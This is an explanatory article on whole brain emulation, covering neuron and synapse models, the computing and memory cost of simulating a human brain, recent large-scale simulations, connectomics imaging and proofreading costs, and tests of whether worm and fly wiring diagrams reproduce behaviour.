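The voltage reaches the threshold of 20 millivolts when e^(−t/20) falls to one third, at t = 20 × ln 3, or about 22 milliseconds. If the input continues, the neuron fires every 22 milliseconds, about 45 times a second. With D at 25 millivolts, it takes 32 milliseconds to reach the threshold and fires about 31 times a second. With D at 20 or below, it never fires, because charge leaks out as fast as it comes in before the voltage reaches the threshold.

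A computer usually updates the voltage in small steps. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, it adds (0.1/20) × (30 − V) to the voltage V each time. That is 0.15 millivolts on the first step and less on each later one, and the voltage crosses the threshold on step 220. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating one millisecond of the neuron's activity takes between 4 and 40 operations (single additions or multiplications).

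This one-variable model neuron cannot reproduce the behavior of many real neurons, which fire in bursts or change their threshold depending on their recent activity. The Izhikevich model adds a second variable for the cell's recovery and can imitate many of these patterns, but neither variable corresponds to a particular ion channel.

The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which dates from 1952 and experiments on the giant axon of the squid, represents the channels explicitly:

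C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h (V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴ (V − E_K) − g_L (V − E_L)

Here C is the membrane's capacity to store charge and I is the incoming current. The other three terms are the currents through sodium channels, potassium channels and a constant leak. Each g is the maximum conductance of one type of channel, and each E is the voltage at which that channel's current stops. The variables m, h and n lie between 0 and 1 and represent how far the channels' gates are open, and each changes at a rate that depends on the voltage.

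A rising voltage opens the m gates, which lets in sodium and raises the voltage further. Then the slower h gates shut off the sodium while the n gates let potassium out, and the voltage falls. These equations produce the threshold and reset that the programmer of an integrate-and-fire neuron has to choose. A modeller can also test what happens if a drug blocks half of the potassium channels, which the simpler model can't represent. The extra detail increases the computation to between a few hundred and well over a thousand operations per millisecond.

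Multi-compartment models, such as those Blue Brain used, also represent a neuron's shape. They divide the cell into segments, each with its own voltage and channels, and let current flow between neighbouring segments, so the result can depend on where an input arrives. Two inputs close together on one branch may set off a local spike there, but may do nothing if they arrive on different branches. A point neuron adds them up the same way in both cases. Some models have thousands of segments, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that two to five may often be enough to capture how the branches and the cell body affect each other.

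Each added mechanism also adds more parameters to measure, and a detailed model with guessed values may predict a neuron's behaviour no better than a simple one. Simulating individual atoms doesn't solve this problem, because such simulations typically cover picoseconds to nanoseconds, and a few microseconds at most, while ion channels often take milliseconds or longer to open.

### Synapses and learning

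In the models that need the least computation, a synapse is a fixed number that sets how strongly each spike affects the receiving neuron. More realistic models make this effect rise and fade over time. The Tsodyks-Markram model also includes short-term fatigue, in which each spike uses up some of the synapse's limited resources. If every spike uses half of what is left and the next arrives before the synapse recovers, three spikes in a row have relative strengths of 1, 1/2 and 1/4. The synapse recovers within seconds, so this mechanism can't store a memory for longer than that.

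Simulating long-term plasticity, which lasting memories need, may require more biological detail than simulating moment-to-moment activity. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, cites medical evidence for this. People who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak, so the processes that carry signals from second to second seem robust. Learning is easier to disturb. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, impair the formation of memories, and sleep loss disrupts their storage through mechanisms that involve making new proteins. The usual plasticity rules depend only on the timing of spikes, so they have no variables for the effects of drugs or sleep loss.

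The essay concludes that a model with slightly wrong learning rules might behave normally at first and then drift, much like a person on long-term medication. This drift would be a serious defect in a copy of a particular person but would matter less for AGI. However, the evidence comes from brains whose chemistry is mostly intact, and a model's learning rules could be wrong in ways that no drug can imitate. A model with no long-term plasticity might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not form new memories.

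### Counting the operations

For a model of moderate detail, Zanichelli and colleagues assume Hodgkin-Huxley neurons with five compartments each and Tsodyks-Markram synapses, and they leave out long-term plasticity. Their data give a total of about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second for a human brain running in real time. The LessWrong essay reconstructs the sum in an appendix that was mostly the work of the AI model Claude, and the arithmetic is easy to check:

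- Updating one synapse takes 8 operations. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds there are 10,000 updates a second, so each synapse costs 80,000 operations a second.
- The brain has about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ synapses, which together cost 1.36 × 10¹⁹ operations a second.
- Each neuron costs 3.45 million operations a second, so 86 billion of them cost 3 × 10¹⁷.

Synapses account for 98% of the total computation, and nobody knows exactly how many there are. Zanichelli and colleagues give a range of 100 to 1,000 trillion for the whole brain, which by the same method would put the total between about 8 × 10¹⁸ and 8 × 10¹⁹. Using 500 compartments per neuron instead of five would multiply the computation for neurons by a hundred but only about triple the total.

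Emulation could require more computation than either this figure or the roadmap's 10²² for an electrical model. The 2025 scenario omits neuromodulators, non-neuronal brain cells and long-term plasticity. If emulation needs the lower levels of the table, it will require vastly more computation. The roadmap's estimates ranged from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations a second.

Matching a brain's abilities may take far less computing power than copying its mechanisms. In a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith's central estimate was that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to perform the brain's tasks with a suitable program. That is about 14,000 times less than the emulation figure. Like Moravec's estimate, it applies only if someone has found such a program.

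### Why memory and communication are the bottleneck

El Capitan can perform about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, so eight such machines could in theory do the arithmetic for a human brain in real time. In practice, they would spend most of their time waiting for data. Each synapse needs only 8 operations per step, but the processor must first fetch the synapse's current state, about 16 bytes, from memory. Doing this for 1.7 × 10¹⁴ synapses 10,000 times a second means reading 2.7 × 10¹⁹ bytes every second.

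Nvidia's H100, a graphics processor (GPU) widely used for AI, can do about 22 operations of the relevant kind in the time it takes to read one byte, but the simulation requires only half an operation per byte. By the LessWrong essay's figures, around 209,000 H100s could handle the arithmetic, but reading the synapses fast enough would take about 9 million. Zanichelli and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion by comparing their estimate with the peak speed of xAI's Colossus cluster. As the essay points out, that peak relies on circuits built to multiply dense tables of numbers, which are of little use for the scattered connections of a brain.

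An event-driven simulator avoids much of this traffic. Most synapses are idle most of the time, and their state decays along a known curve between spikes, so the simulator can update a synapse only when a spike arrives. Each update takes about 100 operations, so a synapse that receives one spike a second needs about 100 operations a second instead of 80,000. The neurons still need updating at every step, which limits the overall saving to about fortyfold. The essay's estimate is ten- to fiftyfold once the overheads of a large cluster are included. The saving is smaller when neurons fire more often.

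Synapses take up memory even when idle, and at 16 bytes each, 170 trillion synapses fill 2.7 petabytes, equal to the fast memory of 34,000 H100s. By the essay's central estimate, adding long-term plasticity would roughly double both the storage and the arithmetic. Most learning processes are slow and need few extra operations, but tracking the calcium at each synapse could need many. Memory capacity has also grown more slowly than arithmetic speed. El Capitan has 540 times the 10 terabytes of memory that Japan's Earth Simulator had in 2004, but about 42,000 times its peak speed.

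The processors also have to exchange data about which neurons have fired. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) identifies this as the main bottleneck in simulating large networks of point neurons on any type of processor. Spikes are hard to send efficiently because they are small, numerous and bound for many different processors. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that messages in its human-scale model averaged 357 bytes, while network links work best with packets of several thousand bytes. Sent individually, such messages would use about 4% of a link's capacity.

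CerebroSim deals with this partly by bundling messages that are going the same way. It also takes advantage of the time that real spikes need to travel along an axon. These delays average 76 steps in the model, so a spike often isn't due until long after the neuron fires, and the network can deliver it while the processors do other work. The whole program ran 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast with this method as with standard ways of broadcasting messages. But when Feng and colleagues doubled the number of computers simulating a half-size brain, from 9,216 to 18,432, efficiency dropped from 93% to 71%, because the processors no longer had enough computation to do while messages were being delivered.

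Communication also limits how much faster than a living brain an emulation could run. If the simulation advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, the machine has 100 microseconds to finish each step at real-time speed, but only one microsecond at a hundred times that speed. That is less than the 1.07 microseconds a single hop takes across the network of LineShine, the Chinese supercomputer that ran CerebroSim. AI Impacts, a research group, estimates that the brain sends between 1.8 × 10¹³ and 6.4 × 10¹⁴ signals across its connections each second. Ordinary computers that can handle this much traffic would also do very roughly 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, if their ratio of computation to communication matched that of the few machines AI Impacts compared.

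### The largest runs

Simulations of this kind have grown quickly. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) lists two earlier ones on Japan's K computer. The first had 1.86 billion neurons and took about 2,480 seconds to simulate one second of activity. The later one had 6 billion neurons and took 322 seconds. The recent large models differ mainly in whether they use their computing power for more neurons or for more detail in each one.

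| Model | Machine | Neurons | Synapses | Type of neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain, 2024 | 14,012 GPUs | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Point |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | Fugaku | 9 million | 26 billion | Biophysical, with branches |
| Random network, 2025 | 1,024 GPUs of Leonardo | 230 million | 2.6 trillion | Point |
| Random network, projected | JUPITER | 20 billion | 100 trillion | Point |
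| Human brain, 2026 | LineShine | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Point |

The mouse cortex model has the most detailed neurons. It follows electrical signals along each cell's branches and through its synapses, according to Liz Dueweke of the Allen Institute, an American research centre that worked on the model. Feng and colleagues report that the run used 145,728 of Fugaku's computers and sustained an estimated 7.3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, less than 2% of their peak speed.

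Golosio and colleagues ran a model of 32 visual areas in the macaque monkey on just 32 GPUs, 15 times slower than real time. The model had 4 million point neurons and 24 billion synapses, nearly as many synapses as the simulated mouse cortex. The two simulations ran on machines too different for an exact comparison, but much of the extra computation for the mouse cortex comes from its neurons' branches and ion channels.

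The JUPITER entry is a forecast by Golosio and colleagues, who calculate that this supercomputer at Jülich in Germany could hold a network with about as many neurons and synapses as the human cortex. The largest network they ran, on Leonardo in Italy, was about ninety times smaller. For larger networks, they measured memory use and construction time by having a few GPUs build their share of a hypothetical full network, without simulating any activity. The network in these scaling tests also has no anatomy, as each neuron receives 11,250 connections from others chosen at random.

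For the 2024 human-scale model, Lu and colleagues divided the brain into cubes 3 millimetres across, estimated the number of neurons in each from MRI, and set the strength of the connections between cubes using scans of the brain's fibre bundles. They then adjusted the synapses until the model's activity resembled the scans of people looking at pictures and rating them. The simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, depending on how often the neurons fired. Its activity correlated with the human scans at 0.75 across the cortex and above 0.98 in the regions that received the input, and it predicted people's emotional ratings of the pictures with a correlation of 0.66.

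These correlations are weak evidence that the model works like the brain. The team had tuned the model on scans from the same kind of task, and a cube of that size contains about two million neurons on average. A scanner records only their combined effect on blood flow, so very many different circuits would produce the same scan. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, the model matches some coarse outputs, but nobody can tell whether its rule F resembles the brain's f. The model also has only about 560 synapses per neuron, whereas 170 trillion synapses shared among 86 billion neurons would average nearly 2,000.

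LineShine's model has twice as many synapses as Lu's, but it doesn't match a particular brain much more closely. Feng and colleagues also took the number of neurons and the connections between regions from scans, and drew the strengths and delays of individual synapses at random. They left out plasticity because they thought there was too little evidence to set its parameters. To test the model, they compared the firing of 5,638 neurons under "normal" and "epileptic" settings, and described the normal firing as steadier. The run sustained 2.4 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, about 1% of the machine's peak.

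An earlier model came closer to testing a function. In 2021 a Japanese team simulated a human-scale cerebellum, with 68 billion neurons, on the K computer and checked it against a reflex that moves the eyes to follow a shifting scene. The main output cells varied their firing between 50 and 80 spikes a second, within the 20 to 100 found in animal studies. The result is encouraging, but the test was loose and did not cover the rest of the brain.

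None of these models meets Zanichelli and colleagues' minimum for an emulation, because none takes its connections from a complete map of the synapses it represents. The mouse model also includes only the cortex, so it has only about an eighth of the mouse brain's neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap called for a full scan and a database of the brain's parts before anyone tried to run a whole brain, but the human-scale projects went ahead without either. These projects are useful as tests of computers and software, and they show that computers can now run a network with as many neurons as a human brain.

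These simulations are efficient partly because they have no real wiring to preserve. CerebroSim can save memory by not storing its synapses. Each time a neuron fires, the program regenerates the neuron's list of connections by giving a random-number generator the same starting number as before. In a test on a small part of the brain, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 22% of its previous level. This method works only because the synapses are random and never change. If a synapse's strength reflects something an animal learned, a random-number generator can't reproduce it, so the computer has to store it.

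## How the wiring of a brain is extracted

A simulation with real connections instead of random ones needs a connectome, which is a map of the connections between neurons. So far, researchers have only been able to make one from a dead brain. They preserve the brain chemically, cut or shave it into layers a few tens of nanometres thick, photograph every layer, and use software to follow each neuron from picture to picture. People then correct the software's mistakes.

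### Why the pictures have to be so sharp

A synapse is 200 to 800 nanometres across, but the gap between the two cells is only 20 to 30 nanometres wide, and the thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres across. Neurons lie pressed against each other, so tracing an axon requires seeing the membranes that separate it from its neighbours. The images are made of voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels. With voxels 10 nanometres wide, a thin axon is five voxels across and has a visible outline, but with voxels 50 nanometres wide, it is only one voxel across, and that voxel also contains parts of whatever is next to the axon.

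Zanichelli and colleagues report that specialists usually ask for voxels of 10 to 20 nanometres. Collins, Huffman and Koene (2025), in *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics*, accept voxels of up to 18 nanometres in every direction, or 13 nanometres in the plane of the slice if the slices are up to 46 nanometres thick.

Ordinary light microscopes can't separate points closer than about 250 nanometres. Electron microscopes easily can, but electrons don't travel far through tissue, which is the main reason the process destroys the brain. A transmission electron microscope sends its beam through the sample, so the sample has to be a slice 30 to 100 nanometres thick. A scanning electron microscope records only the surface, so its operators have to remove each layer to see the one below. X-rays can pass through several millimetres of tissue and have come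 close to a resolution of 30 nanometres. They might avoid most of the slicing, but the dose would still kill a living brain, and the work needs time at a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator that many other scientists want to use.

### Fixing, slicing and imaging

As the animal dies, technicians pump a fixative through its blood vessels to lock the proteins in place. They then remove the brain and soak it in heavy metals such as osmium, which make the membranes visible under an electron microscope. These stains can now penetrate a whole mouse brain fairly evenly.

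A diamond knife then cuts the slices. One automated system, GridTape, collects more than 4,000 of them a day on a tape that electrons can pass through. Each slice is about a square millimetre, so Collins and colleagues calculate that one such machine would need eight and a half years for a mouse brain. A wider blade would shorten this. Some laboratories instead use a beam of ions to remove 5 to 20 nanometres at a time from the face of a block. This gives finer and more even layers, but nobody can image a layer again once the beam has removed it. Slices cut with a knife can fold, tear or get lost, and a thin axon that enters a missing slice may have several plausible continuations on the other side.

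Imaging a cubic millimetre of brain tissue takes months. Six modified transmission microscopes working together took six months. A scanning microscope that splits its beam into 61 smaller ones took 326 days to image the same volume of human cortex. The latest model has 91 beams and can record 3.6 billion voxels a second in bursts. Zanichelli and colleagues expect it to average 100 to 200 million a second, because imaging stops for sample changes and repairs.

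### Tracing neurons and correcting the mistakes

Software first lines up each image with its neighbours and removes any warping. The best methods now misalign as few as 0.06% of image pairs. Scientists had cut the male fruit fly's nervous system, which a team finished mapping in 2026, into blocks that no longer fitted together smoothly. International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* reports that Google used a generative AI model to redraw the tissue at the joins as if it had never been cut. That makes tracing easier, although a mistake in the redrawn tissue could connect the wrong cells.

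Next, a program identifies which voxels belong to which neuron. Google's flood-filling networks start from a point inside a cell and spread outwards until they reach its membrane on every side. They make split errors, which break one neuron into pieces, and merge errors, which join pieces of different neurons.

Even a tiny error rate matters because axons are long. Some in the human body run from the cortex to the lower spinal cord, and one millimetre of axon can cross 50,000 layers 20 nanometres thick. If the program had a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing track of the axon at each layer, its chance of following the whole millimetre correctly would be 0.9999^50,000, which is less than 1%.

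This is why connectomics needs proofreaders, who look at the traced neurons in three dimensions and cut or join them by hand. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* describes a dataset in which the software had traced most dendrites, the branches that receive signals, nearly completely, but had often attached parts of other cells to them. The axons needed cleaning and extending, and the team fully corrected those of only 84 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that proofreading the nearby part of one large mouse neuron's axon takes about 40 hours, or $400 at $10 an hour. According to E11 Bio (2024), a non-profit research organisation, proofreading makes up more than 95% of the cost of a connectome.

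Google's PATHFINDER automates much of the proofreader's judgement. It starts with short segments of neurons, proposes many ways to join them, and uses a separate model to score whether each result has the shape of a real neuron. On electron microscope images of a block of mouse cortex, it let people proofread up to 84 times as much tissue in a given time as earlier estimates had assumed.

In *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping*, Januszewski and Rieger (2026) improved PATHFINDER slightly by adding artificial neuron shapes to its training data. Experts couldn't tell these shapes from real ones. Errors fell by 4.4%, which they say would save one person 157 years of proofreading on a whole mouse brain. If 4.4% of the proofreading takes 157 years, all of it would take one person about 3,600 years.

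Other groups are also trying to reduce manual proofreading. *Autoproof* (2025) describes a system, tested on the male fly, that would deliver 90% of the benefit of guided proofreading at a fifth of the cost. The system also attached 200,000 loose fragments to neurons without human help. This would have taken a proofreader four years, but it completed only another 1.3% of the fly's connections. *ConnectomeBench2* (Brown, Farkas and colleagues, 2026) collected 716,485 corrections made by human proofreaders in mouse, human, zebrafish and fly datasets, and trained a model on them. The paper still describes proofreading as the step that limits the speed of the whole process.

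### Enlarging the brain

Expansion microscopy enlarges tissue so that an ordinary light microscope, rather than an electron microscope, can resolve details that would otherwise be too small. Scientists soak the tissue in chemicals that form a gel, attach its proteins to the gel, break down whatever holds the tissue together, and add water. The gel swells and pulls the proteins apart while roughly preserving their arrangement.

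*Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue* (Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues, 2025) was the first study to use this approach to trace all the neurons in a piece of brain. Its method, LICONN, swells mouse tissue about 16-fold in each direction with two expanding gels, applied in turn. This improves the microscope's effective resolution to about 20 nanometres across the image and 50 in depth. To check that people could follow axons in these images, the team used mice in which a few neurons produced a fluorescent protein. Two tracers who couldn't see the fluorescence followed 37 stretches of axon and made an error in one, a rate of about one error per millimetre.

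LICONN can also show which molecules are present. Antibodies that stick to particular proteins distinguish synapses that excite the receiving cell from those that inhibit it. Electron microscopy is not directly compatible with such labels. The team trained a neural network to predict where some of these proteins are from the shape of the tissue alone, which saves rounds of staining.

So far, researchers have used LICONN only on very small samples. Tavakoli and colleagues imaged about 0.001 cubic millimetres of cortex, roughly one 500,000th of a mouse brain, in six and a half hours. The volume they fully proofread came from a separate piece of hippocampus and was less than a tenth as large. At the same speed, one microscope would take about 285 days to image a cubic millimetre, slightly less than the 61-beam electron microscope took. The electron images had more than four times as many voxels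 in the same volume, so this comparison slightly favours LICONN. But LICONN needs only a standard laboratory microscope, and the electron microscope cost about $4 million.

Much faster light microscopes exist. Collins and colleagues calculate that one of them, combined with 4.5-fold expansion, could image a mouse brain in under five years, but nobody has done this. The experiment behind the calculation used only twofold expansion and could not resolve some of the dendrites and synapses. Researchers also don't yet have a reliable way to cut expanded brains into blocks that fit under the microscope. A human brain expanded 24-fold could be more than three and a half metres long.

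### Giving each neuron its own label

Protein barcodes would reduce the need to trace each neuron continuously. Viruses carry genes for a set of marker proteins into the brain, and each infected neuron makes a random combination of them. Scientists then apply antibodies for a few markers at a time, photograph the tissue, wash it and repeat. If two fragments on either side of a damaged slice have the same combination, they probably belong to the same neuron.

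With 25 markers, each either present or absent, there are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible barcodes. The human brain has far more neurons than that, so many would share a barcode. This matters most when two connected neurons share one. If a neuron has 5,000 partners, the chance that at least one has the same barcode is about 5,000 in 34 million, or 0.015%. That would affect around 13 million neurons in a human brain, close to Zanichelli and colleagues' estimate of 10 million. Software could separate most of these by their position.

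E11 Bio has combined barcodes with expansion microscopy in about 0.01 cubic millimetres of mouse hippocampus, where the barcodes made automatic tracing of the labelled neurons about eight times more accurate. The main obstacle to using barcodes throughout a brain is getting their genes into every cell. One virus injected into the bloodstream reaches only 5 to 20% of cells, and neurons without a barcode still need ordinary tracing.

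### The maps so far

In 1986, John White, Sydney Brenner and their colleagues published the first connectome, that of the worm *C. elegans*. They had traced every neuron by hand on photographic prints, combining images from several animals. The table lists the main datasets as of late 2026.

| Animal | Tissue | Neurons | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | Whole nervous system | 300 | Complete, about ten datasets |
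| Fruit fly larva | Brain | 3,000 | Complete |
| Adult female fly | Brain | 139,255 | Complete |
| Adult male fly | Brain and nerve cord | 166,000 | Complete |
| Larval zebrafish | Brain | 100,000 | Proofreading under way |
| Mouse | 1 mm³ of visual cortex | 120,000 | About 1,700 neurons fully proofread |
| Human | 1 mm³ of temporal cortex | 16,000 | 104 neurons fully proofread |

The male fly map is the largest complete wiring map. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, announced its publication in September, and a map of a female's brain and nerve cord has also come out. The nerve cord is the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so these maps include much of the wiring between the brain and the muscles. For zebrafish, Google has released a preliminary dataset with both the wiring and the recorded activity of the same animal's brain.

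Even a complete map has gaps. Januszewski and Jain count 125 million connections in the male fly, while International Business Times reports more than 300 million. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) reports that only 40.1% of the connections have a proofread neuron at both ends, which would explain the difference. Many of the others presumably involve thin twigs that nobody has attached to a cell. Nexithon Technologies also puts the proofreading at 44 person-years, or about half an hour per neuron, compared with the 40 hours for a large mouse neuron.

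No project has come close to mapping a whole mouse brain. Current projects aim to map 10 cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3% of the brain, and the US programme BRAIN CONNECTS is studying whether mapping the rest is feasible. Google recently began mapping a small section of mouse brain. In April 2026, Januszewski and Rieger described whole mammalian brains as "far out of reach".

### A human brain in microscope-years

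A human brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres contains about 1.2 × 10²¹ voxels 10 nanometres across, the size Merkle chose in 1989. One 91-beam electron microscope imaging 200 million voxels a second would need 6 × 10¹² seconds, or about 190,000 years, to image them all. Finishing in ten years would take 19,000 microscopes, which would cost $76 billion at $4 million each.

Collins and colleagues used the measured or projected speeds of particular instruments instead, and their results vary widely.

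| Method | Price of one microscope | Mouse brain | Human brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission, as used for 1 mm³ | $250,000 | 1,500 years | 3.6 million years |
| Scanning, 61 beams | $4 million | 438 years | 1.05 million years |
| Transmission, improved | $500,000 | 140 years | 333,000 years |
| Light microscope, 4.5-fold expansion (untested) | $300,000 | 4.7 years | 11,400 years |

The estimate of a million years for the 61-beam microscope is more than five times the 190,000 above. The human cortex project used smaller voxels, so there were nearly twice as many to record, and its microscope averaged only about 67 million voxels a second. Any figure in microscope-years depends heavily on the voxel size and on how much of the time the microscope is working.

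Storing the images is a smaller problem than taking them. At two bytes per voxel, images of a human brain would fill 2.4 zettabytes, about 15% of the world's estimated digital storage in 2025. But software can already compress electron microscope images 128-fold without making tracing noticeably worse. At the 2023 price of $11 a terabyte, the compressed images would cost about $200 million to store.

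### Why the cost estimates differ

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, studied what it would take to map a mouse brain. According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, the study estimated that imaging would cost $200–300 million and proofreading another $7–21 billion, and that the project could take 17 years. Zanichelli and colleagues give only a lower bound for the proofreading cost, "upwards of $1 billion". Asimov Press now expects the entire map to cost about $100 million and take five years, thanks to expansion microscopy, E11's barcodes and PATHFINDER.

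Most of that difference comes from assumptions about human labour. Wellcome's range works out to $100–300 of proofreading for each of the mouse's 70 million neurons, while Asimov Press's total is about $1.40 per neuron, including imaging. PATHFINDER alone could account for most of the difference, since dividing $7–21 billion by 84 gives $83–250 million.

The speed of PATHFINDER gives another check on this. Asimov Press says it can proofread about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour. At that rate, a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres would take 7.4 million hours, or about 3,700 years of full-time work. This is very close to the 3,600 person-years implied by Januszewski and Rieger, so the hours are probably those of human proofreaders using the tool. At $10 an hour they would cost $74 million, which just fits into the $100 million budget if imaging becomes very cheap. At $50 an hour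 they would cost $370 million.

The table scales these figures up to a human brain, which has 2,400 times the volume. None of the sources claims that the costs would scale this simply.

| Estimate | Mouse | Human, scaled by volume |
|---|---|---|
| Wellcome 2023, proofreading | $7–21 billion | $17–50 trillion |
| Wellcome 2023, imaging | $200–300 million | $480–720 billion |
| PATHFINDER's speed at $10 an hour, proofreading | $74 million | $180 billion |
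| Asimov Press, entire map | $100 million | $240 billion |

Mapping a human brain for a few billion dollars would require much more than the methods behind the $100 million mouse map. The imaging is affordable on paper, since $1 billion would buy about 3,300 of the untested light-microscope systems in the earlier table, and they could photograph a human brain in three and a half years. But proofreading at PATHFINDER's current speed would add $180 billion, so the total could fall to a few billion only if software took over about 99% of the remaining proofreading. Zanichelli and colleagues are less optimistic in their web edition, where they extend the historical cost trend to about $1 per neuron by 2030, or $86 billion for a human brain.

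The $17–50 trillion figure is a poor guide to what a human connectome will cost, because it assumes that people will keep correcting neurons as slowly as they did in 2023. The $100 million estimate for a mouse connectome is more plausible but still a forecast. The three technologies it relies on have each worked in small pieces of tissue, and PATHFINDER's best results come from electron microscope images, whereas expansion microscopy and barcoding use light microscopes. Collins and colleagues, who are enthusiastic about expansion microscopy, expect an electron microscope map of a mouse brain to cost at least several hundred million dollars.

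### What a wiring diagram leaves out

A connectome made with an electron microscope shows where synapses are, but not directly how strong they are. Modellers can estimate the strength from the size of a synapse or from the number of synapses joining two neurons, which can be 60 or more. The images also don't show receptors or ion channels. Antibodies can reveal some of these in expanded tissue, but current methods can detect only about 20 proteins, and nobody has applied them to a whole mammalian brain.

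Gap junctions are easy to miss because they are only about 2 nanometres wide. LICONN can find some of them by labelling the proteins they are made of. Tavakoli and colleagues did this for the junctions between astrocytes, which are support cells rather than neurons.

Neuromodulators are even harder to map. A neuropeptide can drift away from the cell that releases it and act on any nearby neuron with the right receptor, so no synapse marks the connection. To include these signals, a map would need to show which cells release each chemical and which can detect it. Biologists can use fluorescent sensors to watch neuromodulators in living animals, but they have reliable sensors for only about 12 to 15 of the hundreds of these chemicals.

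Researchers can recover some of this missing information by recording a brain's activity before they preserve it, as they did for the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, and then adjusting a model's unknown values until it reproduces the recordings. This is practical for a zebrafish larva, which is transparent. In a mouse, light microscopes can pick out single cells only to a depth of about 1.5 millimetres, and the largest recordings cover about a million neurons, or roughly 1% of the brain. For deeper neurons, modellers would have to work out what each one does from its shape, its connections and any molecules they had labelled.

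## Whether a wiring diagram is enough to reproduce behaviour

Brute-force emulation depends on the claim that a computer simulation will behave like an animal if it combines an accurate map of the animal's neurons and synapses with general rules for each type of neuron. These rules cover properties such as how quickly the neuron responds and whether it excites or inhibits its targets. If the claim is true, a dead brain contains nearly everything a modeller needs. Researchers can already test the claim in small animals.

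A wiring diagram doesn't give each neuron's threshold or the effect of each synapse, so reproducing behaviour from it depends largely on how far general rules can supply these values. If neurons of the same type behave alike, a modeller can measure a few and apply the results to the rest; otherwise, every neuron has to be measured. Grouping neurons by type helps least in the animal with the fewest neurons.

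### Forty years with the worm's wiring

Biologists have had the wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but nobody has built a model that does everything the worm does. The worm's 302 neurons belong to 118 classes, an average of fewer than three per class, so biologists can infer little about the other neurons from measuring one. The neurons are also tiny and hard to reach with an electrode, so laboratories have recorded the electrical behaviour of only some classes.

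The wiring is also a poor guide to where signals go. Francesco Randi and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, used light to switch on neurons in the worm's head one at a time while recording how the others responded. They measured more than 23,000 pairs, and the responses differed from the predictions of models based on the wiring. Some signals disappeared in mutant worms that have trouble releasing neuropeptides, so some signals must travel outside the synapses. Recordings only partly make up for this. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the best ones capture about half of the worm's neurons at once, usually too slowly to follow fast changes and for no more than a few hours.

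OpenWorm, a volunteer project, has built a detailed simulation of the worm's body and separate models of its neurons. The simulated body swims convincingly if programmers send a wave of contraction along its muscles. Getting the model neurons to produce that wave by the same mechanism as a real worm's neurons has been much harder.

BAAIWorm, a 2024 model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, comes closer to reproducing a worm's behaviour. It has multi-compartment models of 136 neurons, a body with 96 muscles and a simulated pool of fluid. Food stimulates the sensory neurons, the motor neurons drive the muscles, and the worm zigzags towards the food much as a real one does. But the wiring diagram supplied only the list of connections. The team adjusted the connection strengths until the activity of pairs of simulated neurons was about as correlated as in recordings of the same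 pairs in living worms. BAAIWorm is therefore evidence that wiring plus recordings can reproduce one behaviour with fewer than half of the worm's neurons. It doesn't support the stronger claim that wiring plus general rules would be enough.

### A fly brain with one adjustable number

The evidence that a wiring diagram is enough to reproduce behaviour is stronger in the fruit fly. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) turns the connectome of a female fly into a working model of 127,400 identical leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. The connectome supplies the number of synapses between each pair of neurons. Software predicts from the electron microscope images which neurotransmitter each neuron releases, and this determines whether the neuron excites or inhibits others.

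The team took every value from earlier work except the strength of a single synapse, which they set at 0.275 millivolts because it made the model's feeding muscles respond sensibly to sugar. A simulated neuron rests 7 millivolts below its threshold, and its input fades within a few milliseconds, so one synapse has very little effect. By the model's equations, a single spike must arrive through about 160 synapses at once to make a resting neuron fire. If the sending neuron fires 100 times a second, its effects build up and about 50 synapses are enough.

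To run an experiment, the team makes some sensory neurons fire and watches which others follow. When they activated the neurons that taste sugar, the activity reached MN9 in every run. MN9 is a motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis, the tube it eats through. When the team shuffled the connection strengths at random, MN9 responded in only 1 of 100 runs. The comparison slightly favours the real wiring, because the team had chosen the synaptic strength to suit it, but the gap is too large for that to be the main explanation.

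Of the model's 164 tested predictions, 91% were correct. Most of the predictions were tested in a single experiment, in which the team used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time, and checked whether the proboscis lifted. The model predicted that 11 types would lift it, and 10 did. It missed four others that also did. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, but predicting no effect for every type would have been right about 92, because only 14 had any effect. The 10 out of 11 is more impressive, since 11 types chosen at random would have included only one or two that worked. For the predictions outside this experiment, the accuracy was 84%.

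Some of the correct predictions were surprising. Biologists had thought that Ir94e neurons, a little-understood group of taste neurons, attracted flies to salt. In the model these neurons suppressed feeding, though too weakly to cancel a strong taste of sugar, and living flies behaved the same way. In a separate circuit for cleaning the antennae, two groups of touch neurons connect to the same cell, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. From these counts alone, one would expect both groups to activate the cell. The model predicted that only the first would, and recordings confirmed it. The second group apparently also excites three inhibitory neurons that cancel its effect, although nobody has tested this explanation in a fly.

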